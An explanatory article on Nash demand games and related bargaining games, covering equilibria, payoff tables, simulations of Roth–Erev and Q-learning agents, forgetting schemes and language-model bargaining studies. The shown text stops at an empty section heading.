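# How reinforcement learners and language models divide a surplus in Nash demand games

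## What is a Nash demand game, and what can a learning agent do in it?

A Nash demand game is a simple model of bargaining in which two players divide a surplus, usually a sum of money. Each player demands a share without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to no more than the surplus, each player gets the share they demanded. Otherwise, both get a low fixed payoff, which is zero in most versions. The players cannot talk beforehand or revise their demands.

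The game is named after the mathematician John Nash. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) described two ways to build a theory of bargaining. A theorist can list the properties a reasonable settlement should have and deduce which settlement has them, or can model the negotiation as a game in which each player acts alone. The demand game comes from the second approach. Philosophers and economists have since used it to study how customs of fair division arise, and it also suits the more recent question of how programs that learn from experience divide things.

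### The rules, and what happens on failure

Freeborn (2022), in *The Invention of New Strategies in Bargaining Games*, defines the game generally by a set of payoff pairs that the players can reach by agreeing and a "disagreement point" that lists what each of them gets if they fail. This definition allows the players to value the surplus differently and to get different payoffs if they fail to agree. Divide-the-dollar is the symmetric case, in which the surplus is worth 1 and each player's payoff equals the fraction received. If player 1 demands x and player 2 demands y, they get those amounts when x + y ≤ 1, and otherwise both get 0.

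Experimenters sometimes change the failure payoff while keeping the game's name, and the change matters a great deal. In a prompt from *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), two players demand whole numbers out of a prize of 20. If the demands total more than 20, the player with the strictly lower demand still collects 80% of that demand. Suppose one player demands 12 and the other 8. The player demanding 8 cannot do better under the ordinary rule, but under this one can demand 11 instead and collect 8.8. Among pairs of demands that total exactly 20, only 10–10 and 9–11 leave neither player able to gain this way.

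*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a game further from the original. Two agents split hats, books and balls, and if they request more of an item than there is, each gets a share proportional to its request. Two agents who both ask for all ten hats get five each. The best request in any single round is therefore everything, and no hats are left unallocated. Results from games like this are weak evidence about how agents behave when incompatible demands leave them with nothing.

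### Why equilibrium does not settle the split

The Nash equilibrium is the usual tool for predicting play. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, define it as a set of actions, one for each player, such that no player can get an outcome they prefer by changing only their own action.

In divide-the-dollar this rules out very little. If player 2 demands 1 − x, player 1's best demand is x, because asking for less gets less, and asking for more pushes the total past 1 and leaves player 1 with nothing. The same reasoning holds for player 2. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly the whole is therefore an equilibrium, including 50–50, 90–10 and 99–1.

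There is also a wasteful equilibrium in which both players demand the whole surplus and get nothing. Neither gains by lowering their demand alone, because the other player's demand leaves nothing to claim.

Theorists have proposed ways to narrow this down. The published version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) changes the game so that a pair of demands slightly too large for the surplus still has some chance of success. Nash's other approach starts from desirable properties and picks the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. In divide-the-dollar that product is x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 1/2. This is a good argument for recommending the equal split, but it doesn't guarantee that two programs learning by trial and error will find it.

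Much of the difficulty survives when the players have only three demands to choose from: 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Hankins and Vanderschraaf call this the 3-Piece Nash Demand Game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* (2021). Its payoffs follow directly from the rules, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Player 2 demands 1/3 | Player 2 demands 1/2 | Player 2 demands 2/3 |
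|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 demands 1/3** | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| **Player 1 demands 1/2** | 1/2, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 demands 2/3** | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The equilibria are the equal split in the middle cell and the unequal splits in two of the corners, where one player gets 2/3 and the other 1/3. A demand of 1/3 is safe because it earns 1/3 whatever the partner demands. A demand of 2/3 earns something only when the partner demands 1/3, so it beats the safe demand on average only if the partner does that more than half the time. Against a partner who picks among the three demands at random, 1/3 and 1/2 both earn 1/3 on average, and 2/3 earns 2/9. The best demand therefore depends on how the partner tends to play, which is still changing when both players are learning.

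### Reinforcement learners and language-model agents

A reinforcement learner is a program that tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that have brought higher rewards. The designer supplies the possible demands and turns the payoff into a reward, and the program has to learn the rest of the game by playing.

Freeborn's learners use a simple scheme called Roth–Erev learning. Each learner keeps a weight for each demand in its repertoire and picks demands with probability proportional to their weights. Suppose one player demands 0.3, which has weight 1.0, and the other demands 0.5, which has weight 1.5. The total doesn't exceed the surplus, so each player adds the amount it received to the weight of the demand it used, and the weights rise to 1.3 and 2.0. If the players had demanded 0.7 and 0.4, the total would have exceeded the surplus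 and the weights would not have changed.

Past play affects a learner like this only through its weights. Other designs let the learner observe what just happened. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2024) models the repeated game as a decision problem for a single player, who observes the previous round's two demands, chooses its next demand and collects a reward. With 10 Czech crowns on the table and whole-number demands from 1 to 9, there are 81 possible pairs of previous demands, and the player can respond differently to each. The reward can also differ from the money earned. Guy and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the gap between the total demanded and the total available.

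Many studies use independent learners, programs that each learn from their own rewards and treat the other player as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that this treatment is exact while the other player's behaviour stays fixed but fails when both players are learning. For example, a demand of 2/3 may earn a high reward for a thousand rounds and then stop doing so because the partner has learned to demand more.

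A language-model agent, by contrast, is a program trained to continue text, and it plays by reading a description of the game and writing an answer. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 such models on 38 games. Each prompt started with the payoffs and the number of rounds, then listed past actions and payoffs round by round, and ended with a request for the next move. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, ran divide-the-dollar for five rounds and showed each model the other's demand and written reasoning after every round.

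A language model receives its reward as text. In an ordinary experiment its parameters (the numbers learned in training) do not change during play, so it can adapt only by reading the record of earlier rounds, and it loses the adaptation if the record is removed. The goal usually comes as text too. The *Level-k* prompt, for example, includes a sentence about wanting to maximise one's payoff. Before its first round, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing about sharing and haggling, while a reinforcement learner typically starts without such training. Researchers can also combine the two approaches by using the payoffs to train a language model further.

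### Patterns of repeated play and how to measure them

Over many rounds, two measures capture most of what matters. Efficiency is the fraction of the surplus that the players actually receive, averaged over rounds. If r₁ and r₂ are the two players' average rewards and the surplus is 1, efficiency is r₁ + r₂. Inequality is the absolute difference between those averages, |r₁ − r₂|. Here is how the main patterns score in the three-demand game:

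| Pattern | Example | Average rewards | Efficiency | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1/2 and 1/2 every round | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unequal convention | 2/3 and 1/3 every round | 2/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Persistent over-demanding | 2/3 and 2/3 every round | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persistent under-claiming | 1/3 and 1/3 every round | 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Taking turns | 2/3 and 1/3, then 1/3 and 2/3, and so on | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
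| Cycling | both 2/3, then both 1/3, and so on | 1/6, 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |

A convention is a pattern of compatible demands that each player does best to follow as long as the other does. The unequal convention can therefore last even if the poorer player would prefer a different one. That player would get nothing by raising its demand from 1/3 to 1/2 while the other still demands 2/3.

Taking turns requires a cue that both players follow, such as the round number or who got more last time. *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (Vanderschraaf, 2018) treats alternation in a related bargaining problem as a correlated equilibrium, in which the players tie their choices to a common signal and neither gains by ignoring it. A learner that keeps only a fixed set of weights cannot follow such a cue. Cycling can happen when players adjust too strongly. If both start at 2/3 and always pick the best reply to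 the other's last demand, they both drop to 1/3, then both go back up to 2/3 because each could have had more.

Neither measure is enough alone, since two players who fail in every round are perfectly equal. The absolute value in the definition of inequality keeps opposite differences from cancelling out in an average across pairs. Suppose that half of a hundred pairs of learners settle with player 1 taking 2/3, and the other half with player 2 taking 2/3. Players 1 and 2 then earn the same on average, although every pair is unequal. Freeborn reports both the absolute and the signed difference, so readers can spot such cases.

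Average demands can be even more misleading. Suppose two players each demand 1/3 half the time and 2/3 half the time, independently. The average demand is 1/2, the same as under the equal split. But in a quarter of rounds both demand 2/3 and get nothing, and in another quarter both demand 1/3 and leave a third of the surplus unclaimed. The demands add up to exactly the whole surplus in only half the rounds. Each player earns 1/3 on average, so efficiency is 2/3.

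The players may also stay stuck there, because this mixture is an equilibrium. Against such a partner, a demand of 1/3 always earns 1/3, and a demand of 2/3 earns 2/3 half the time, so both average 1/3. A demand of 1/2 averages only 1/4. Guy and colleagues instead measure the success rate, the share of rounds with compatible demands. Here it would be 75%, higher than the efficiency, because rounds in which the players claim less than the whole surplus still count as successes.

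### Ultimatum and dictator games

Many bargaining experiments use one of two related games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and the other sees it and then accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has no say. Affonso's set of games includes both of these and a demand game, each with 100 tokens to divide. If players care only about their own tokens, the ultimatum proposer should offer 1 token and the responder should accept it, while the dictator should keep everything. According to Affonso, people are more generous, typically offering 40 to 50 tokens as proposers and giving away 20 to 30 as dictators.

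The hard part of the demand game is that both players have to guess what the other will demand, and ultimatum and dictator games leave this out. An ultimatum responder knows the offer, so a failure there is a deliberate refusal. In a demand game, the players can fail even if each would have accepted the other's terms. For example, human proposers in an ultimatum game normally keep about 60 of 100 tokens and offer 40, but two players who each demand 60 in a demand game get nothing. Ultimatum offers are some evidence of what a player expects others to refuse, and dictator gifts are some evidence of how much it gives when the other player can't refuse. Both are much weaker evidence of whether two players can make compatible demands.

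### Self-play and cross-play

Agents that learned together may have picked up habits that only work with each other, so their results may depend on whom they play. Self-play is play between agents that trained together, or between copies of one agent. Cross-play is play between agents that trained separately. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used cross-play as an easy test, reasoning that if agents from separate runs of the same training method cannot coordinate with each other, they are unlikely to coordinate with people or with differently trained programs.

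*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard scoring for fully cooperative games, in which both players receive the same reward. Researchers train several pairs separately, match player 1 from each pair with player 2 from every pair, and put the scores in a grid. Scores on the diagonal, where the partners trained together, are self-play scores, and the rest are cross-play scores. A large gap between the average self-play and cross-play scores means that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training.

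The same grid works for demand games, with efficiency as the score. Suppose one pair has learned to give player 1 the 2/3 share and another has learned to give it to player 2. Both pairs have a self-play efficiency of 1. If they swap partners, one new pair has two agents who each demand 2/3 and get nothing, and the other has two agents who each demand 1/3 and together collect 2/3 of the surplus. Cross-play efficiency therefore averages 1/3. If both pairs had learned the equal split, swapping partners would not have lowered efficiency. In a demand game, each cell also needs a measure of inequality, because the two players' rewards can differ.

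The terms mean something slightly different for language models. Potter and colleagues matched 23 models in 276 pairs, 253 of two different models and 23 of a model with a copy of itself. The copies never trained as partners, but they have all the same habits from training.

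## Do simple reinforcement learners settle on an equal split?

Simple reinforcement learners don't reliably settle on an equal split. When two of them play divide-the-dollar, they tend to end up nearer to an equal split than to an extreme one, but many pairs settle on clearly unequal shares, and nearly all of them waste part of the surplus. Most of the evidence comes from simulations of Roth–Erev learning, a rule simple enough that a little arithmetic explains why demanding half has an advantage and why that advantage often isn't enough to produce an equal split.

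### How Roth–Erev learning works

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, used the rule to explain how people's play changes with experience in laboratory games. They based it on findings from psychology that people and animals tend to repeat choices that have turned out well, and that learning is fast at first and then slows down.

Under this rule, a learner picks each demand with probability equal to that demand's weight divided by the sum of the weights, then adds what it earned to the weight of the demand it picked.

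Suppose both players start with a weight of 1 on each demand in the game with three demands, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Player 1 picks 1/2 and player 2 picks 1/3. The total is 5/6, so both succeed. Player 1's weight for 1/2 rises to 1.5 out of a new total of 3.5, so its chance of demanding 1/2 next time rises from 33% to 43%. Player 2's weight for 1/3 rises to 1.33 out of 3.33, so its chance of demanding 1/3 rises to 40%.

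When a demand fails, every weight stays the same, so the demand becomes rarer only if other demands gain weight. The rule also doesn't account for what other demands would have earned. In the round above, player 2 could have received 1/2 by demanding it, but its weights respond only to the 1/3 it earned.

### Why half starts with an advantage

The weight of a demand s grows in a given round only if the learner picks s and the opponent leaves room for it. So the expected gain in weight is

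p(s) × s × P(opponent demands at most 1 − s),

where p(s) is the probability that the learner picks s. A higher demand brings a larger reward but fits less often.

Suppose that the opponent picks evenly among 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A demand of 0.5 fits with five of those nine demands, and a demand of 0.8 fits with two. Multiplying each demand by its chance of fitting gives the average reward each time the learner uses it:

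| Demand | Chance that it fits | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9/9 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 8/9 | 0.178 |
| 0.3 | 7/9 | 0.233 |
| 0.4 | 6/9 | 0.267 |
| 0.5 | 5/9 | 0.278 |
| 0.6 | 4/9 | 0.267 |
| 0.7 | 3/9 | 0.233 |
| 0.8 | 2/9 | 0.178 |
| 0.9 | 1/9 | 0.100 |

Against an opponent that picks evenly among the nine demands, demanding half earns the most, about 4% more than demanding 0.4 or 0.6. If the learner also starts by picking evenly, its average reward is 0.204. Demands that earn more than this average, which are those from 0.3 to 0.7, tend to become more likely. Early learning therefore mainly moves the learner away from extreme demands, with a slight preference for the middle.

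If the opponent were equally likely to demand any fraction, the average reward for demanding s would be s(1 − s), the same product that Nash's theory maximises in divide-the-dollar. But here the product depends on the opponent demanding at random, which a learning opponent soon stops doing.

If the opponent in the three-demand game instead demands 2/3 in 80% of rounds, and 1/2 and 1/3 in 10% each, the best reply is 1/3. A demand of 1/3 always fits and earns 0.33. A demand of 1/2 fits in only 20% of rounds and earns 0.10 on average, and a demand of 2/3 earns 0.07. A demand of 1/3 earns more than 1/2 whenever the opponent demands 2/3 in more than a third of rounds.

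Once the learner demands 1/3 in more than three quarters of rounds, 2/3 is sure to be the opponent's best demand, and the opponent already usually makes it. Each player's behaviour then reinforces the other's. Early luck with a high demand can be enough to start this pattern.

### Why unequal splits last

The total weight, Q, grows with every reward, so each new reward is a smaller fraction of it. Suppose a learner has a third of its weight on a demand that then earns 1/2. If Q is 3, the probability of that demand jumps by almost 10 percentage points. If Q is 300, it rises by about a tenth of a point. More generally, the expected change in the probability of a demand is roughly

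p(s) × (average reward from s − average reward overall) / Q.

The numerator is the comparison that drives a standard model of evolving populations, and *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* links the rule's long-run behaviour to a version of that model. The denominator produces lock-in. A learner that earns 0.4 per round has a Q of about 4,000 after 10,000 rounds, so a change in the partner's behaviour at that point takes thousands of rounds to have much effect.

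Theory also gives little reason to expect learners to escape an unequal convention once they are close to it. Ianni (2012), in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement*, proved that when the average motion of this process approaches a resting point fast enough, the actual path of learning stays close to that motion from some time on, with probability close to 1. The condition holds near any strict Nash equilibrium, where each player would do worse by changing its demand alone. In divide-the-dollar, a split of 2/3 and 1/3 is a strict equilibrium, as is an equal split.

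The poorer player's weights grow more slowly, which works against inequality. After 1,000 rounds of a 0.75–0.25 split, the richer player has gained about 750 in weight and the poorer one about 250, so the poorer player still tries other demands more often. When it demands more than 0.25 against the richer player's 0.75, neither gets anything, which slows the growth of the richer player's weight on 0.75. Simulations are needed to determine whether this effect outweighs those that favor inequality.

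### Learners that have to invent their demands

In Freeborn's simulations, learners must invent any compromise demands themselves. Each starts with two demands, everything and nothing, and an option to invent a new one, all with a weight of 1. A learner that draws the invention option picks a random fraction between 0 and 1, plays it immediately and keeps it for later use. The invention option never gains weight, so if the learner's demands have a total weight of W, the chance of inventing is 1/(1 + W). This chance starts at one in three and falls as rewards add to W.

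Invention never stops completely. The total weight can rise by at most 1 per round, so the chance of inventing in round n is at least 1/(n + 2), and these chances sum to infinity over an endless run. But invention becomes very rare. If the total weight rises by 0.42 per round, the average reward in these runs, a learner would invent roughly 23 demands in 100,000 rounds, with only five or six of them in the last 90,000.

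Freeborn ran 10,000 pairs of learners for 100,000 rounds each. The mean demand was 0.46 and the mean reward was 0.42. The two players' average rewards differed by 0.20 on average, equivalent to one player receiving 0.52 and the other 0.32. Only 46% of players had an average reward between 0.4 and 0.6. About 15% of the surplus went to neither player.

At least half of that waste comes from rounds in which the players asked for too little. The players' demands add up to about 0.92 on average and their rewards to about 0.84, so demands in failed rounds account for the 0.08 difference. Total demands exceed 1 in every failed round, so at most about 8% of rounds failed, and those failures explain at most about 0.08 of the 0.16 wasted. Asking for too little fits a learning rule that uses only what the learner earned and ignores what it could have earned.

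Freeborn attributes the unequal pairs to early luck. If player 1 succeeds a few times with a high demand x while weights are still small, player 2 can then gain weight only on demands of 1 − x or less. By the time player 2 might invent a better demand, player 1 no longer responds to occasional failures.

Having both players draw their demands from one shared pool of weights, as if a single program were playing both sides, removes most of the inequality but saves very little of the wasted surplus. Mean demand and mean reward are both 0.43, and the standard deviation of the average reward across runs drops from 0.13 to 0.05. A demand above half cannot take over the pool, because both players would then make it and earn nothing. With separate weights, one player can specialise in high demands and the other in low ones.

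### Forgetting and experimenting

If lock-in comes from accumulated rewards, an obvious remedy is to let learners forget. Freeborn tried this in three ways:

- **Proportional forgetting:** with some probability each round, the learner picks one of its demands, with heavier ones more likely, and takes 1 off its weight.
- **Uniform forgetting:** the same, except that every demand on the list is equally likely to lose weight.
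- **Discounting:** every round, the learner shrinks all its weights by a small percentage.

Proportional forgetting sets a minimum for the poorer player's share. Suppose the probability of forgetting is 0.3. A demand that the learner almost always makes then loses an average of 0.3 in weight per round. If that demand is 0.2, it gains at most 0.2 per round, so its weight falls by at least 0.1 and it can't stay dominant. A demand above 0.7 can't last either, because it depends on the other player asking for less than 0.3. In the 100,000-round runs, this setting cut the average reward gap from 0.20 to 0.15 and raised the mean reward from 0.42 to 0.47.

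It also produced a few very bad runs. In one of them, player 1 forgot the demand for everything almost at once, which left only the demand for nothing. Player 2 then learned to demand everything, so almost any new demand player 1 invented pushed the total above the surplus. Both players earned zero in most of the first 1,000 rounds. Near the end they were moving towards demands of about 0.6 and 0.25, which still left some of the surplus unclaimed.

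Discounting works by keeping the total weight small. If a learner earns r and loses a fraction d of its weight each round, the total levels off near r/d. With r at 0.5 and d at 1%, that is 50, so the learner still invents in about one round in 50. With d at 5%, the total can't get much above 10, and each player invents in at least one round in 11. Those inventions cause failures, which lower the weights further and lead to still more invention. In Freeborn's results, the mean reward falls from 0.43 with d at 1% to 0.23 with d at 5%.

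To find where such changes stop helping, Freeborn, in *Efficiency and Fairness Trade-offs in Two Player Bargaining Games* (2023), ran 10,000 pairs for 10,000 rounds at each of many settings. These learners start with no demands and have to invent all of them. The study adds a memory limit, under which learners use only the rewards from the most recent rounds, and a fixed chance of inventing that doesn't fall with experience. (Here the learners start with the demand for nothing, so that they have something to play.) Freeborn reports a fairness score, which in the tabulated results amounts to 1 minus inequality. The table below converts it back to inequality and gives selected settings:

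| Change to the learner | Setting | Efficiency | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Proportional forgetting | 30% chance per round | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| | 40% | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Uniform forgetting | 14% chance per round | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| | 46% | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| | 52% | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Discounting | 0.3% per round | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| | 2.4% | 0.48 | 0.01 |
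| Memory limit | last 160 rounds | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| | last 20 rounds | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Fixed chance of inventing | 0.6% per round | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| | 3.2% | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Random demands, no learning | – | 0.33 | 0 |

A little forgetting raises efficiency by freeing pairs from wasteful habits, but it does not reliably reduce inequality. Under uniform forgetting, inequality rises at first. Freeborn attributes this to chance, which can make one player forget its high demands early on while the other keeps them.

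When players forget a lot, they earn equal but low rewards. The bottom row shows the limit, where both players demand random fractions. Their demands fit within the surplus half the time, and when they do, each player gets 1/3 on average. So each earns 1/6 per round, and efficiency is 1/3. Their average rewards are equal in the long run even though they haven't agreed on a split.

Freeborn concludes that efficiency and fairness rise together only over a limited range of settings and often trade off against each other. This holds when forgetting increases beyond the best settings, but several settings improve both measures compared with no forgetting. The clearest example is uniform forgetting at 46%, which cuts inequality from 0.19 to 0.03 and still raises efficiency. This is probably because weak demands absorb much of the forgetting until only one strong demand is left, which must then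 earn more than 0.46 per round to survive.

The right setting is hard to choose in advance. At 46% the players receive 86% of the surplus, but at 52% they receive only half. A designer who tuned the learners for one game could easily end up with a setting that loses much of the surplus in another.

Adding a fixed chance of inventing to the basic rule gives worse results than leaving the rule unchanged. With a fixed chance, the highest efficiency is 0.76, with an inequality of about 0.29. Learners do better when they experiment heavily at the start and then less and less. The basic rule already makes them do this, but they stop responding before they have found a good split.

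### Starting weights and slow learning in ultimatum games

Roth and Erev simulated an ultimatum game, a market in which buyers bid for a single object, and a game about paying for a public good, but not a demand game. In the market, simulated play quickly reached the extreme outcome that standard theory predicts, and in the public-good game it moved steadily towards it. In the ultimatum game, play stayed far from the predicted outcome for a very long time.

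Their simplified ultimatum game is fairly close to a demand game. The proposer demands a whole number from 1 to 9 out of 10, and the responder chooses the highest demand it will accept. A responder that accepts at most 6 in effect insists on at least 4, and the pair fails to agree if the two claims total more than 10. Every split from 9–1 to 1–9 is a Nash equilibrium. Unlike in a demand game, the responder gets whatever the proposer doesn't take, so nothing goes unclaimed. A responder that accepts every demand therefore never does worse than one that sets a lower maximum. In a demand game, a player that makes the lowest demand gets less than it could have whenever its partner leaves room for more.

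Roth and Erev ran 100 pairs from random starting weights, using a version of the rule that permanently drops any option whose probability falls below 1%. After 100,000 rounds, only 35 proposers had settled on a single demand. Seven settled on 5, nine on 6, eight on 7 and three on 9, the demand that theory predicts. Some of these demands were needlessly low. In one pair the proposer settled on 7 after 26,865 rounds, although the responder would have accepted 8.

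Play moves slowly because proposers learn faster than responders. A proposer whose demand of 9 is refused gets nothing, when an accepted demand of 6 would have earned 6, so proposers soon give up very high demands. A responder who refuses a demand of 9 loses only 1, so responders are slow to learn to accept such demands. Once proposers rarely make them, responders have almost no chance to learn.

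Forgetting changed the ultimatum results considerably and led to very unequal splits. When Roth and Erev discounted weights by 0.1% per round and let 5% of each reward spill over to neighbouring options, 8 was the most likely demand in 80 of the 100 pairs after 100,000 rounds. They followed five pairs to a million rounds, and all five reached 9. Responders in the ultimatum game face a weak but constant pressure to accept more often, and forgetting keeps the learners flexible long enough for that pressure to take effect. In Freeborn's demand games, by contrast, discounting reduced inequality, so a training change that makes learners fairer in one of these games may make them less fair in the other.

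Starting weights mattered too. Roth and Erev took them from people's first two rounds of play in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States. An even split was the most common proposal in all four countries, but the spread of other proposals and refusals differed. The most common demand typically moved from 5 to 6 within about four rounds in simulations that started from the Israeli data, but typically hadn't moved after 1,000 rounds in those that started from the Slovenian data. People behaved similarly over ten rounds, with the most common demand rising to 60% in Israel and staying at 50% in Slovenia.

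Researchers still often use the ultimatum game to study how fairness arises. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), players in most earlier game-theoretic models imitated others who were doing better, while some newer models use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action.

### Does the result depend on the set-up?

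Some of the waste in Freeborn's simulations could be an artefact of letting players demand any fraction, since two players who invent fractions at random will practically never make demands that add up to exactly 1. To check this, Freeborn allowed only multiples of 0.05. Pairs could then fit exactly, for example at 0.45 and 0.55, and some did so almost every round. But the mean reward rose only from 0.42 to 0.44, which cut waste to about 12%, and the average reward gap went from 0.20 to 0.22. The continuous menu therefore explains only a small part of the waste and none of the inequality. A menu of three demands would be a much harsher test, because a player couldn't move from 2/3 towards half in small steps.

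The learners' starting point is a more serious limitation. Freeborn also ran learners that began with no demands, and the results barely changed, with a mean reward of 0.43 and a gap of 0.21. But both starting points treat the two players alike and favour no particular compromise, so these runs don't test what happens when one learner arrives with a strong habit of demanding 2/3. Its partner would probably learn to demand less, because that would be the best reply, and in the ultimatum simulations differences in starting weights could persist for at least 1,000 rounds.

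The total of the starting weights matters as well as their pattern. In Roth and Erev's ultimatum game, the nine starting weights add up to 10. If the weights are equal, a single reward of 5 raises the probability of that demand from 11% to 41%. With a total of 100, the same reward raises it only to 15%. Smaller starting weights give early luck more influence over how a pair later plays. Roth and Erev briefly tried the larger total and noticed that learning was slower at first, but they noticed no other difference.

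Efficiency rises slowly when the learners run for longer. Among learners that start with no demands and never forget, average efficiency is 0.78 over 10,000 rounds in Freeborn's later study and about 0.86 over 100,000 rounds in the earlier one. If the two programs are otherwise equivalent, the learners still wasted about 13% of the surplus in the last 90,000 rounds. Inequality didn't fall with longer runs. It was 0.19 in the shorter ones and 0.21 in the longer ones.

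The two studies may not be equivalent, however. In the later one, a newly invented demand starts with a weight of 1, while in a worked example in the earlier one, it starts with only the reward it has just earned. Their results for uniform forgetting also differ. With a 30% chance of forgetting per round, the longer runs ended with more inequality than runs without forgetting (0.26 against 0.20), and the shorter runs with slightly less (0.17 against 0.19). Proportional forgetting at the same rate reduced inequality in both studies, so it is the better-supported remedy.

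## Does it help if the learner remembers, predicts or minimises regret?

Roth–Erev learners respond only to their own earnings, and they respond less over time. One improvement is to let a learner respond to its partner's demands. How well this works depends on how much of the past the learner uses and whether it looks ahead. Learners using the more capable rules waste much less of the surplus, but under several of these rules they still settle on unequal splits.

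### Replying to the partner's last demand

Two players who always make the best reply to each other's last demand can get stuck in a cycle, as in the three-demand game. If both start at 0.6 in divide-the-dollar, both alternate between 0.6 and 0.4 in step. Together they collect nothing in one round and 0.8 in the next, so their joint payoff averages 0.4, little better than the 0.33 they would get from random demands.

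If the players update in turn, the cycle ends at once. Player 1 drops to 0.4 while player 2 stays at 0.6, and then neither can gain by moving. They split the whole surplus unequally, and who gets more depends on the order of moves. If both had started at 0.4, player 1 would have moved first, to 0.6, and kept the larger share.

### Replying to the whole record

A steadier learner uses a rule called fictitious play. It treats the frequency of each demand its partner has made so far as the probability that the partner will make that demand next, then picks the demand with the highest expected payoff.

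This doesn't always end the cycle. Suppose the players can demand only 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, and both start at 0.6. A demand of 0.4 always earns 0.4, so 0.6 is better only if the partner has demanded 0.4 in more than two thirds of past rounds. Both players therefore demand 0.4 until that share passes two thirds, then both try 0.6 in the same round and get nothing. They end up repeating two rounds of 0.4 and one of 0.6, with an efficiency of 0.53. Neither tries 0.5, because it would earn only about 0.33 against a partner with that record. The record doesn't show that the partner's high demands always come in the same rounds as the player's own.

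The cycle lasts only because the two records stay identical. If the players toss coins when 0.4 and 0.6 look equally good, player 1 may demand 0.4 while player 2 demands 0.6. Each then has more reason to repeat its demand, because player 1 has seen another high demand and player 2 another low one. Every further round strengthens both beliefs. The same reasoning applies to any exact split, including the equal one, once each player's demand is the best reply to both the record and the partner's current demand.

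*Conditional Universal Consistency* reports a similar pattern for a randomised version of fictitious play in which players sort past rounds into categories and learn separately within each. Play can keep cycling if all players sort the rounds the same way, but it converges to a Nash equilibrium in one example where they sort them differently.

Vanderschraaf studied inductive learners, which also form their expectations from repeated experience, and found that they can learn a variety of conventions in the same bargaining problem. He argues that two of these conventions, equal shares of the good and equal gains in payoff, can come to stand out as obvious choices. The two are the same in divide-the-dollar, but if each unit of the good were worth twice as much to player 1 as to player 2, equal gains would give player 1 only a third of it. He concludes that equal gains tends to prevail when the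 two differ. This conclusion requires a common scale for the players' payoffs, which a designer can supply more easily for two programs than for two people.

A learner that predicts well won't necessarily bargain well. Klein, Marx and Scheller argue that agents who maximise expected utility in repeated bargaining games do worse than agents with some other strategies, because an agent's actions affect the quality of its later beliefs. A fictitious player has a related weakness, because it treats its partner's demands as unaffected by its own.

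### Q-learning with a memory of the last round

Q-learning lets a learner take some of that influence into account. The learner keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each demand a in each situation s, where s can be the pair of demands from the last round. After making demand a, receiving reward r and arriving in the new situation s′, it updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q in s′]

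The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. The learner usually picks the demand with the highest value and occasionally tries one at random.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and two players have long demanded half each. The value of continuing is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. If player 1 tries 2/3, it earns nothing that round. If the partner keeps demanding half, the new situation is worth 5, so the entry for 2/3 moves towards 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. But if the partner demands 2/3 for three rounds before returning to half, player 1 can get at most 1/3 in each of those rounds, and the entry moves towards about 4.1. Player 1 can learn that demanding more than half lowers its later payoffs, even though its table contains no explicit model of the partner.

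Punishment matters more in games where cooperation isn't an equilibrium of a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) found that two Q-learners that remember one round can settle on "Grim", a strategy that cooperates only until somebody defects. In one simulation, a learner reached Grim with a discount factor of 0.2, although theory predicted constant defection below 0.4. In divide-the-dollar, if the two demands add up to exactly the whole dollar, a player who demands more already loses that round's reward, so punishment is less necessary.

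Players who remember the last round can also use it to take turns, with whoever got 2/3 last time demanding 1/3 next and the other player doing the reverse. This is particularly useful when the available demands don't include half. *Learning to Take Turns* (Vanderschraaf and Skyrms, 2003) shows that players can learn to take turns spontaneously if they use a version of fictitious play that looks for patterns in the order of play.

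A learner needs to remember what the other players did as well as its own actions. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* describes early studies of the minority game, in which many players choose between two options and those on the less popular side win. Learners that tracked only their own past actions produced large, persistent fluctuations because they lacked information about the others. But a larger memory takes longer to fill. With nine possible demands, a table that values each next demand given both players' last demands has 729 entries, and the learner updates only one of them per round.

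### Planning with a model of the partner

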